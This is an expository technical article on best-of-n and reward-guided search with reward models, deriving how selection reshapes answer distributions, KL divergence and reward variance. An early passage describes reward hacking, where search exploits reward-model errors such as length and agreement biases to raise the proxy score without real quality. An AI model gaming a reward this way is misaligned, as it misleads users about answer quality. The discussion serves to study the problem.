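# Inference-time search against reward models and its effect on output variance

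## Language models, reward models and search at the time of use

Inference-time search is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. A program generates several candidate answers to a prompt, or several continuations of a partial answer, scores them with a second model called a reward model, and keeps those that score well. The simplest version, best-of-n, generates n complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. Reward-guided decoding uses the scores while the answer is being written, to choose the next word or block of words. The main alternative to inference-time search is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that techniques related to best-of-n often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra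 computation on each query.

Search is possible because a language model does not hold one fixed answer to a prompt. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

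p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For each prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over complete answers, and asking the same question twice means drawing from that distribution twice. The unmodified model that supplies the candidate answers is called the reference model. In the formal setting of *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), this model may already have been fine-tuned, and the search procedure needs only to draw answers from it and look up their probabilities and scores.

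### From comparisons to a score

Helpfulness has no formula, so developers usually start from comparisons. An annotator, or another AI model, sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. The usual way to turn such marks into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the chance that a judge prefers one answer to the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

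Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the gap is one point and an 88% chance if it is two. To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. They then adjust the weights to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the comparisons. This loss is 0.31 for a pair in which the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

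Lambert points out that adding the same constant to both scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged, so only the difference between them matters. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the training loss does not determine how scores on one prompt should compare with scores on another. An answer that scores 3 on a cookery question may be no better than one that scores 1 on a legal question.

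A high score does not guarantee a good answer. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish the proxy reward, which is the computable score, from the true reward, which is the quality people want, such as the correctness of a proof or the usefulness of advice to the person who asked. The two differ for several reasons. The reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons and fits them imperfectly, and annotators in a controlled setting may want different things from later users. The labels also have biases. According to the survey of earlier work in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, which can lead a reward model to treat length as a sign of quality.

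Agreement with the user is another such habit. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each model scored the correct option highest when the user suggested no answer. When the prompt included the user's answer, all five showed a statistically significant bias towards agreeing with it, though the four newer models did much better than the oldest. Written instructions to the labeller do not reliably remove the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma supplied preferences guided by the constitution written for Anthropic's model Claude. That constitution discourages flattery, but the reward model fitted to those preferences still gave flattery a positive weight.

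The reward model's score is still useful despite these faults, and a better reward model generally improves search. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's average benchmark score and the average performance of best-of-n when that model selects the output. But selection can still exploit the reward model's errors, and a gain in proxy reward that comes from those errors is called reward hacking.

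### How far a distribution has moved

Fine-tuning and search both shift probability from some answers to others. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the reference model's distribution and q the changed one, then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

with the sum running over all answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q puts weight on answers that p made rare.

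Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use a model with only two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability ½. Suppose that some method raises the good output to ¾. (Drawing twice and keeping the better output does exactly this.) The divergence is then

¾ log(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log(¼ ÷ ½) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

When the reference model gives the good output half the time, a method that always returns it has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for this example. If the reference model gave the good output only one time in a hundred, the divergence would be log 100, about 4.6 nats. The same behaviour can therefore have a small or large KL divergence, depending on how much probability the reference model already gave to good answers, a property known as coverage. KL divergence also depends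 on the order of the two distributions. Swapping p and q in the ¾ example gives 0.144 nats instead of 0.131, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, though researchers often call it one.

A small divergence from the reference model is desirable because it largely preserves that model's useful abilities, but even a small divergence can make the answers worse.

### Two ways to use the score

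Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds the score into the weights. After obtaining a reward model, developers let the language model answer a large set of training prompts, score the answers, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The quantity they try to maximise is the average proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

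q(y | x) = p(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential of its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the two-output model, with rewards of 1 and 0, a β of 0.91 turns even odds into three to one, and a β of 0.2 turns them into 148 to one. For a real language model, nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible answer. RLHF approaches the solution through many small training steps and may not reach it.

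Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The awkward Z(x) term cancels in the Bradley–Terry model because both answers in a pair share a prompt. Developers can apply the resulting loss directly to the language model. The loss falls when the model raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the rejected answer's. The comparisons usually come from a fixed dataset, so DPO needs no fresh answers during training and is much simpler to run. Lambert judges that DPO has done slightly worse than reinforcement learning in comparisons so far, and thinks the choice of data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

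Search leaves the model's weights unchanged and is repeated for every prompt. With sixteen candidates, each prompt requires sixteen generations and sixteen scorings, whereas a fine-tuned model requires computation for training in advance but can then answer with one generation. Search lets a developer replace the reward model or change the number of candidates quickly, without retraining the language model. Search by sampling can only return answers that the reference model generates, so in practice it will almost never find a good answer with a probability of one in a million. Rejection sampling, as language-model developers use the term, combines search with fine-tuning. The program generates and scores candidates in the same way, and the developers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring ones. The result counts as a fine-tuned model because the weights have changed.

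### Four meanings of "output variance"

Whether search makes a model's output less variable depends on what varies. At least four quantities go by similar names.

Within-prompt reward variance is the variance of the reward over repeated answers to one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that it equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two independently drawn answers, so it measures how well the reward model separates the answers that a language model is likely to give. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so comparisons across reward models make sense only after normalisation. Razin and colleagues also prove that the time RLHF needs to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in this average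 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Best-of-n, by contrast, uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking them all by the same factor would not change its choice.

The average reward can also vary between prompts. Suppose one prompt has two equally likely answers that score 2.0 and 2.2, and another has two that score −1.0 and −0.8. The variance within each prompt is 0.01, while the variance between their averages, 2.1 and −0.9, is 2.25. Pooling all four scores gives a variance of 2.26, which someone might take as evidence that the model is erratic, although nearly all of the spread comes from the choice of prompt. If the reward model was trained on pairs, even that spread may be an artefact, because adding 3 to both scores on the second prompt removes the variance between prompts without changing any predicted preference. The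 experiments in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) avoid this problem by centring scores within each prompt before comparing them. When the reward is a real mark, such as one for a correct solution and zero for a wrong one, the variance between prompts reflects differences in how hard the problems are.

Output diversity is how much the texts differ, regardless of their rewards. Suppose a model asked to name a grey cat replies "Ash", "Pebble", "Smoky" and "Luna" with equal probability, and a reward model gives each name 0.8. The reward variance is zero, even though the names are all different. Suppose another model answers a multiplication problem with "17 × 24 = 408" half the time and "17 × 24 = 418" the other half, and a correct result earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The texts differ by only one digit, but the reward variance is 0.25, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1. If every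 answer to a prompt is identical, the reward variance must be zero, provided the reward model always gives the same text the same score, but zero variance doesn't show how similar the answers are.

Measured diversity depends on what counts as a difference. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 175 questions from each of a range of models. A judge model then grouped the answers that one agent could sincerely hold at once. It found an average of 1.5 groups per set of 20, while automatic clustering of the same answers by their text embeddings found 6.3. Most of the differences found by clustering were in how the answers were expressed and did not involve conflicting positions. Graham and colleagues argue that even conflicting answers need not indicate confusion, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may have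 no preference between the options.

The remaining quantity is the variance part of error over repeated attempts, which can be measured only when the right answer is known. If the right answer is 10, a model that answers 8 every time has a mean squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 and 12 equally often also has a mean squared error of 4, but all of it is variance because the average answer is right. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to language models, mostly with at least 30 attempts per question and a version of the formula suited to multiple-choice answers. Its main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error.

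The ratio of variance to total error is easy to misread. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented results. A model that picked the right option in eight of nine attempts received the maximum score of 1.000, while a model that picked the same wrong option in eight attempts and the right one in the ninth received 0.125. Both departed from their usual answer once, so their variance was equal. The first scored higher only because it had almost no other error. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test, the ratio was higher for the largest model than for the smallest in two of three model families, but simpler measures, such as how often two attempts disagree, were lower for the largest model in all three. Variance and bias are more informative separately than as a ratio for judging search, because a search that settled on the same wrong answer every time would remove the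 variance without correcting the answer.

Separating these quantities allows more specific questions about search. Does a given method move probability towards high-reward answers, and by how many nats does the resulting distribution diverge from the original model's? Does it reduce variance in the rewards, the prompt averages, the texts or the errors? When do additional candidates start to lower the true reward while raising the proxy reward through the reward model's mistakes? How do the answers compare, in quality and variety, with those of a model fine-tuned towards the same preferences?

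## How best-of-n changes the distribution of answers

Best-of-n draws n candidate answers independently and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Because the candidates are random, the returned answer is random too, so best-of-n defines a new distribution over answers to the prompt.

### Deriving the distribution

Let F(y) be the chance that one answer from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. The draws are independent, so all n candidates score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all n score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. Subtracting leaves the cases in which the top score in the pool is exactly the score of y:

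P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami and colleagues prove this formula assuming that no two answers have the same score. If answers tie, the formula gives their total probability. If the program picks at random among tied candidates, each answer's share of that total is proportional to its reference probability.

Suppose a prompt has five possible answers, A to E, with proxy rewards from 1 to 5. The column for n = 1 shows the reference model's own distribution over these answers.

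| Answer | Proxy reward | F | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.01% | under 0.0001% |
| B | 2 | 0.40 | 30% | 2.6% | under 0.0001% |
| C | 3 | 0.80 | 40% | 38.4% | 2.8% |
| D | 4 | 0.95 | 15% | 40.5% | 41.2% |
| E | 5 | 1.00 | 5% | 18.5% | 56.0% |

The entry for D at n = 4, for example, is 0.95⁴ − 0.80⁴ = 0.405. The average reward rises from 2.75 to 3.75 with four candidates and to 4.53 with sixteen. D, though a good answer, gains probability from A, B and C only at first. It then loses probability to E and is down to 3.8% at n = 64. Only the order of the scores matters, so the table would be the same if E scored 500. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) also point out in *BOND* that selection compounds, so drawing four answers from the best-of-4 distribution and keeping the best gives the best-of-16 distribution, because (F⁴)⁴ = F¹⁶.

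### Reweighting by quantile

A long answer from a real language model usually has a tiny probability, so F and F⁻ almost coincide. It is then easier to describe an answer by its reward quantile u, the share of reference answers that score below it. The difference between uⁿ and the same power a small step lower is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times the step. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the reference probability of an answer at quantile u by

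n·uⁿ⁻¹

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives this weight for continuous rewards. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) applies it to image generators, expressing the expected reward of best-of-n as a weighted average of the reference model's reward quantiles. All quantiles have equal weight when n = 1, and the weight shifts to the upper tail as n grows.

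With four candidates, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a median answer by 0.5 and that of a top answer by 4. With sixteen, the multipliers are about 0.0005 and 16. An answer becomes more likely only if its reward quantile exceeds n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.63 for n = 4 and 0.83 for n = 16. With sixteen candidates, about five-sixths of the reference model's output therefore becomes less likely, and the top tenth makes up 81% of the answers users see.

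For discrete answers with nonzero probability, Sessa and colleagues write the best-of-n probability of an answer y as its reference probability times F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ times a correction between 1 and n, where F(y) is the probability that a draw from the reference model scores no higher than y. Their formula implies that best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was. Best-of-n returns the worst answer only if every draw produces it, which happens with probability pⁿ if the reference model gives that answer probability p.

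### A guaranteed gain within a fixed set of answers

Best-of-n selection shifts the proxy reward upwards. If a reference answer scores at or below some threshold with probability G, then the best of n does so with probability Gⁿ, which is never larger. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, states it in terms of quantiles: each quantile of the best-of-n reward is at least as high as the same quantile of the reference reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the classical result that one distribution dominates another exactly when every non-decreasing function of the score has an equal or higher average under it. Best-of-n therefore cannot lower the mean proxy reward or the probability of exceeding any threshold.

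The dominance guarantee holds for every prompt, every n and every reward model, even one that gives each text an arbitrary number, so it implies nothing about true reward. It also does not determine whether the selected rewards vary less than the original ones, which depends on the shape of the reward distribution.

Best-of-n can return only what the reference model can generate. If an answer has zero probability, F and F⁻ are equal and the formula gives zero for every n. An answer with probability p enters the pool of candidates with chance

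1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For answer E in the table, with p = 0.05, this gives 18.5% for four candidates and 56.0% for sixteen. These are also E's best-of-n probabilities, because E has the highest score and is selected whenever it appears. Any other answer is selected only if it appears and no higher-scoring answer does. An answer with a probability of 1% needs 69 draws for an even chance of appearing in the pool and 299 for a 95% chance. A one-in-a-million answer needs about 693,000 draws for an even chance.

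### How far best-of-n moves from the reference model

In the continuous case the KL divergence follows directly from the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹. It is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats.

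Papers from 2020 onwards had used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that produces two outputs with equal probability, for which the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. Best-of-n returns the lower-reward output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so its KL divergence approaches log 2 as n grows. The formula gives 3.62 nats at n = 100 and grows without limit.

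The discrepancy arises because the same answer can be drawn more than once. Each answer occupies a slice of the quantile scale as wide as its probability, and the formula counts movement within a slice as change even though the text stays the same. Merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence, so the formula may overestimate the divergence but cannot underestimate it. Mroueh uses this kind of argument to extend the bound to tied rewards and infinite sets of answers. He also shows that the bound becomes an equality if each answer has its own reward and the reward's cumulative distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. In the five-answer example, the true divergence is 0.57 nats for n = 4 and 1.69 for n = 16, compared with 0.64 and 1.84 from the formula.

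For long, open-ended answers the error is often negligible. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no answer has a probability above δ, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n overshoots the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million and sixteen candidates, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The error is much larger on prompts with one dominant answer. In their tests of Google's Gemma 9B model on questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around twenty candidates. They propose an estimator based on the reference probability p of the answer that best-of-n returns. It stays near the formula's value while np is small and levels off near log(1/p) when np is large. Experiments that used the formula overstated the divergence best-of-n caused, so the true trade-off was at least as good as the reported one.

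The win rate against the reference model has a similar ceiling, n/(n + 1), when the same reward model selects the answer and judges the comparison. Best-of-n draws n answers from the reference model, and its opponent draws one. Each of these n + 1 answers is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Best-of-n therefore wins 80% of the time with four candidates and 94% with sixteen.

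Ties keep the win rate below that ceiling. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which limits the two-output model to 75% however large n becomes, because half of the answers it is compared with are also good and can only be tied. The five-answer example gives 77% for n = 4 and 92% for n = 16. All these figures depend only on the ranking and would be just as high for a reward model that ranked answers badly.

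### The best possible trade-off

To judge whether best-of-n uses its divergence well, one needs to know the most reward that any method could obtain for the same KL divergence. The answer is the tilted distribution, q* = p·e^(r/β)/Z, where p is the reference model. For any other distribution q, substituting this formula and rearranging gives

average reward under q − β·KL(q ‖ p) = β log Z − β·KL(q ‖ q*)

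The term β log Z does not depend on q, and the last KL divergence is zero only when q equals q*. The tilted distribution therefore uniquely maximizes reward minus a KL penalty. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that it also solves the problem with a fixed KL budget when β is set so that its KL divergence equals the budget.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact expression for the reward gained by optimizing under a KL penalty of weight β. The gain is β times the sum of the KL divergences between the original and optimized distributions, taken in both directions. In the two-output model with β = 0.91, the divergences are 0.131 and 0.144 nats, so the formula gives a gain of 0.25, which matches the rise in average reward from ½ to ¾.

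Sampling from this optimum directly is hard because Z is an infinite sum over strings, as Amini, Vieira and colleagues note in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024). Generating one token at a time does not avoid the problem, because the correct probability of the next token depends on the average of e^(r/β) over every possible continuation. In *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) can calculate these averages by working backwards from the end of the text, because in their simplified model each step depends only on a limited context and the total reward is a sum of local rewards. A typical reward model scores the whole answer at once, so this method does not apply. Soft best-of-n approximates the tilted distribution by drawing n ordinary samples and choosing one with probability proportional to e^(r/β).

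### How close best-of-n comes

Best-of-n is also a tilted distribution, but for a different reward. Its weight, n·uⁿ⁻¹, equals n·e^((n−1) log u), so best-of-n is the exact optimum when the reward is log u and β is 1/(n − 1), as Sessa and colleagues observe. Log u rises by 3.9 between the first percentile and the median but by only 0.7 between the median and the top, so best-of-n does more to avoid bad answers than to find outstanding ones.

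For the original reward, the two distributions coincide only in a special case. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that, for continuous rewards, they are identical if and only if

u = e^((r − b)/(β(n − 1)))

where b is the highest possible reward. Under this condition, each one-point drop in reward divides the quantile by the same factor. A reward model has no particular reason to produce such a pattern, so the practical question is how much best-of-n loses without it.

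In the five-answer example, best-of-n earns slightly less reward than a tilted distribution with the same KL divergence. Best-of-4 averages 3.75 and the matching tilted distribution, with β = 0.95, averages 3.83, so best-of-4 obtains 93% of the possible gain. The probabilities of individual answers differ more than the averages do. Tilting gives E a probability of 30%, compared with 18.5% under best-of-4, but it also gives the poor answer B 7.7%, compared with 2.6%. With sixteen candidates, best-of-n averages 4.53 and the matching tilted distribution averages 4.57, so best-of-n obtains 98% of the possible gain.

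The results are similar for a bell-shaped reward distribution. Mroueh proves that if the reference rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2·KL). Tilting reaches this limit when the rewards are exactly normal. In that case, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77σ, compared with a limit of 1.92σ at its KL divergence, and best-of-1,000 raises it by 3.24σ, compared with a limit of 3.44σ.

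Best-of-n does even better if the goal is win rate, which depends only on ranks. The optimum is then a tilted distribution with u as the reward, and Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-n falls short of it by less than one percentage point. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimum 67.6%. They consider win rate the natural target when the reward comes only from pairwise preferences, since such data do not determine the reward's scale.

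When the sizes of the scores matter, best-of-n can lose reward by using only their ranking. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. With four candidates, best-of-n raises the average reward from 0.09 to 0.24, while a tilted distribution with the same KL divergence reaches 0.32. Best-of-n approaches the optimal curve only at about fifty candidates, when it has very probably drawn the rare, high-reward answer at least once.

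Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the tilted distribution become equivalent as answers grow longer, if n is the exponential of the KL budget. Their proof assumes that the model draws each token independently and that rewards add up across tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, and show that the per-token divergence between the two distributions goes to zero. But the required n is very large for all but the smallest budgets. With a budget of 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer would need e¹⁰, or about 22,000, candidates.

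Measurements on real models are more encouraging at moderate n. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested best-of-n on Pythia-1B's summaries of Reddit posts and Zephyr-7B's responses to harmful prompts. They drew 10,000 reference answers per prompt and reweighted them to estimate a curve of the best reward attainable at each KL divergence. On both tasks, best-of-n lay on or near this curve for n from 1 to 10,000.

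The agreement at the high-KL end is partly guaranteed by the method, because a curve estimated from 10,000 draws cannot rise above the best of those draws, which is the answer best-of-10,000 returns. The result at smaller n does not have this weakness, and it suggests that rewards as lopsided as those in the three-answer example are not typical of these two tasks. Reaching the high-KL end took almost 10,000 generations and as many reward-model calls for each prompt, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider impractical for deployment.

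## When best-of-n reduces the variance of rewards

Best-of-n never lowers the average proxy reward, but it does not always reduce the variance. Over repeated runs on one prompt, the variance of the selected reward can fall steadily as n grows, rise to a ceiling, grow without limit, or rise and then fall. Which of these happens depends mainly on the upper tail of the reference model's rewards. The selected reward is the largest of n draws, so its variance can be studied with the theory of order statistics, which are the values of a random sample arranged by size.

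### Selected quantiles always move closer together

For continuous rewards, the reward quantile u of the selected answer has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which Wang and Ying identify as the Beta(n, 1) distribution. Its mean is n/(n + 1) and the mean of its square is n/(n + 2), so its variance is

n/(n + 2) − n²/(n + 1)² = n / ((n + 1)²(n + 2))

The variance of the selected answer's reward percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.083 for a single answer, 0.027 for n = 4 and 0.0031 for n = 16. Adding a candidate to the n already drawn multiplies the variance by (n + 1)³ / (n(n + 2)(n + 3)), which is below one for every n. The standard deviation falls from 29 percentile points with one answer to 5.5 with sixteen.

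Whether best-of-n reduces the variance of proxy rewards depends partly on the reward model's scale. Suppose one reward model gives each answer its quantile u as a score, and another gives it −ln(1 − u). Both models rank all answers identically, so best-of-n returns the same answers with either. With sixteen candidates, however, the variance of the u scores falls by 96%, while the variance of the −ln(1 − u) scores rises by 58%. Because best-of-n depends only on how rewards rank the answers, Amini and colleagues train a model to imitate it with an objective that uses only that ranking. A change in reward variance is easier to interpret when the reward has natural units, such as marks in an exam.

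### The upper tail decides what happens to the reward

With n candidates, the selected candidate's quantile usually lies within a few multiples of 1/n of the top. The spread of the selected reward therefore depends on how much the reward changes over a step of 1/n in that region. This amount, a(n), is roughly the slope of the reward as a function of the quantile u, taken at u = 1 − 1/n and divided by n. If a(n) shrinks as n grows, so does the variance of the selected reward. Boucheron and Thomas (2012) state in *Concentration Inequalities for Order Statistics* that, for a broad class of distributions with finite variance, the variance of the largest draw divided by a(n)² approaches a constant as n grows.

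The table gives the variance of the selected reward as a multiple of the variance for a single answer.

| Distribution of rewards | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.32 | 0.037 | 0.00001 |
| Normal | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Exponential | 1.42 | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Power law, P(reward > x) = 1/x³ | 2.75 | 7.1 | 113 |
| Right or wrong, 1% right | 3.8 | 12.8 | 0.004 |

When rewards are uniformly distributed, they have a maximum, and many answers score just below it. The reward rises in proportion to the quantile, so a(n) is proportional to 1/n and the variance falls roughly as 1/n².

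Normal rewards have no ceiling, but high values become rare so quickly that the best candidates crowd together. Teichroew (1956), in *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*, tabulated the quantities needed to calculate the variance exactly for samples of up to twenty. For larger samples, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the standard deviation of the largest of n standard normal draws:

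0.5675 − 0.4205 arctan(0.5556 [ln(ln n) − 0.9148])

The variance of the largest of n standard normal draws is 0.49 for n = 4, 0.29 for n = 16 and 0.12 for n = 1,000. For large n, it is approximately π²/(12 ln n). Boucheron and Thomas state this limit for the absolute values of normal draws. It also holds for the draws themselves, because taking absolute values only doubles the upper tail, which has the same effect as replacing n with 2n inside the logarithm. The variance falls so slowly that going from 1,000 candidates to a million only halves it, to about 0.06.

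Exponential rewards are the borderline case. Boucheron and Thomas use a classical result of Alfréd Rényi, who showed that the largest of n exponential draws has the same distribution as

E₁ + E₂/2 + E₃/3 + … + Eₙ/n

where the E's are independent exponential variables with variance 1. The variance of the sum is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². Every extra candidate adds a little, and the total approaches π²/6, or 1.64. Lototsky (2024) derives the limiting distribution directly. The chance that the largest draw is below x + ln n is (1 − e⁻ˣ/n)ⁿ, which tends to exp(−e⁻ˣ), the Gumbel distribution. Wolfram MathWorld's *Extreme Value Distribution* gives its variance as π²/6 when the scale is 1. Further search moves the whole distribution of selected rewards upwards by ln n without narrowing it.

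With heavier tails, a few answers score far above the rest, and the selected reward depends on whether the pool contains one of them. When the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, a(n) grows as the cube root of n, so the variance of the selected reward grows as n^(2/3). If the exponent is 2 or less, even a single answer's reward has infinite variance.

When the reward is simply right or wrong, best-of-n can raise the variance before lowering it. If one answer in a hundred is right and the program can recognise it, best-of-n succeeds with probability s = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the variance of the reward is s(1 − s). The variance rises from 0.0099 for a single answer to a maximum of 0.25 at n = 69, where success and failure are equally likely, and doesn't fall below its starting value until n = 459. On a hard problem, search therefore makes the outcome less predictable over the range of n that most developers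 can afford, because it is starting to succeed. If more than half of the reference answers are right, the variance falls from the first extra candidate.

Extreme value theory sorts the possible limits into three types: bounded tails, heavy tails and an intermediate Gumbel type. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies this classification to best-of-n. The type alone does not determine whether best-of-n reduces variance. Normal and exponential rewards both belong to the Gumbel type, but a(n) shrinks like 1/√(2 ln n) for normal rewards and stays at 1 for exponential ones.

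The gap between the two highest scores in a pool of candidates gives a rough check on the variance of the best-of-n reward. Boucheron and Thomas prove that the variance of the largest draw is at most the average squared gap between the largest and the second largest. For exponential rewards with mean 1, this average is 2 at every n above 1, about 22% more than the variance that the largest draw approaches as n grows. A developer can estimate the bound by running best-of-n repeatedly on a prompt and averaging the squared gaps. A smaller average means a lower upper bound on the variance.

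### What measured rewards look like

Measurements suggest that the normal case applies. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to draw 5,000 completions for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem, and scored them with a Skywork reward model. The main body of the scores was irregular and often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. They report the same pattern for other prompts and models.

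If only the upper tail is normal, the table's figures for normal rewards apply once the candidates almost certainly include an answer from that tail. If the top 10% of rewards follow a normal curve, for example, 16 candidates include at least one of these answers 81% of the time, and 44 candidates do so 99% of the time. At smaller n, the rest of the distribution also affects how much the variance changes. For example, a long lower tail of very bad answers adds a lot to the original variance, and choosing the best of a few candidates removes that contribution.

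Other evidence makes very heavy tails unlikely for typical reward models. According to *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), Kwa and colleagues (2024) concluded that the reward models Pythia-1.4B and Starling-7B have light tails, based on a statistical estimator of tail heaviness and an adversarial search for high-scoring text. Light tails rule out growth like that of the power law in the table, but an exponential tail is also light, so this result alone does not show that the variance falls.

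In the five-answer example used earlier, the variance falls moderately, from 0.99 for a single answer to 0.61 for the best of four and 0.31 for the best of sixteen. Any finite set of answers has a highest reward, so the variance must eventually approach zero as n grows, but it can rise a long way first, as in the right-or-wrong case.

### Tilting can raise the average and keep the variance

The tilted distribution, which is the exact solution to KL-penalised fine-tuning, treats variance differently. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimisation, and let Z(λ) be the average of e^(λr) under the reference model. Beirami and colleagues note that tilted distributions form an exponential family, and a standard property of such families is that the derivatives of ln Z(λ) give the moments of the reward:

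- the first derivative is the mean reward under the tilted distribution
- the second derivative is the variance
- the third derivative is the third central moment, the average cubed deviation from the mean.

The variance changes with λ at a rate equal to the third central moment, because the third derivative is the rate of change of the second. This moment is positive when the reward distribution has a longer tail above its mean, so tilting increases the variance, and negative when the longer tail is below the mean, so tilting reduces it.

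For normal rewards with mean μ and variance σ², ln Z(λ) is μλ + σ²λ²/2. Its third derivative is zero, so the variance stays at σ² however strong the optimisation, while the mean rises to μ + λσ². For exponential rewards with mean 1, tilting produces another exponential distribution, with variance 1/(1 − λ)². This variance is 4 at λ = ½ and grows without limit as λ approaches 1. The tilted distribution does not exist for λ ≥ 1. For a right-or-wrong reward, the variance rises until half the answers are right and then falls, as it does under best-of-n.

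The contrast is clearest when best-of-n and tilting have the same KL divergence from the reference model. For standard normal rewards, best-of-16 has a mean of 1.77 and a variance of 0.29, while the matching tilted distribution has a similar mean, 1.92, but a variance of 1. Tilting returns a reward below 1 about 18% of the time, compared with 6% for best-of-16, and a reward above 3 about 14% of the time, compared with 2%. Tilting produces more of these very high rewards because the factor by which it multiplies an output's reference probability keeps growing with the reward, while for best-of-16 that factor never exceeds 16.

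Similarly, in the five-answer example, the tilted distribution with the same divergence as best-of-4 has a variance of 0.96, barely below the original 0.99, while best-of-4 has a variance of 0.61.

Even if its texts became less varied, a fine-tuned model that reached the ideal solution would therefore not necessarily have more consistent rewards than the reference model. If a fine-tuned model's reward variance does fall, the cause may be the shape of the reward distribution, such as a ceiling on the score, or training that departed from the ideal solution.

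### True reward narrows less than proxy reward

These calculations concern proxy reward. Selection affects true reward only to the extent that the two are related.

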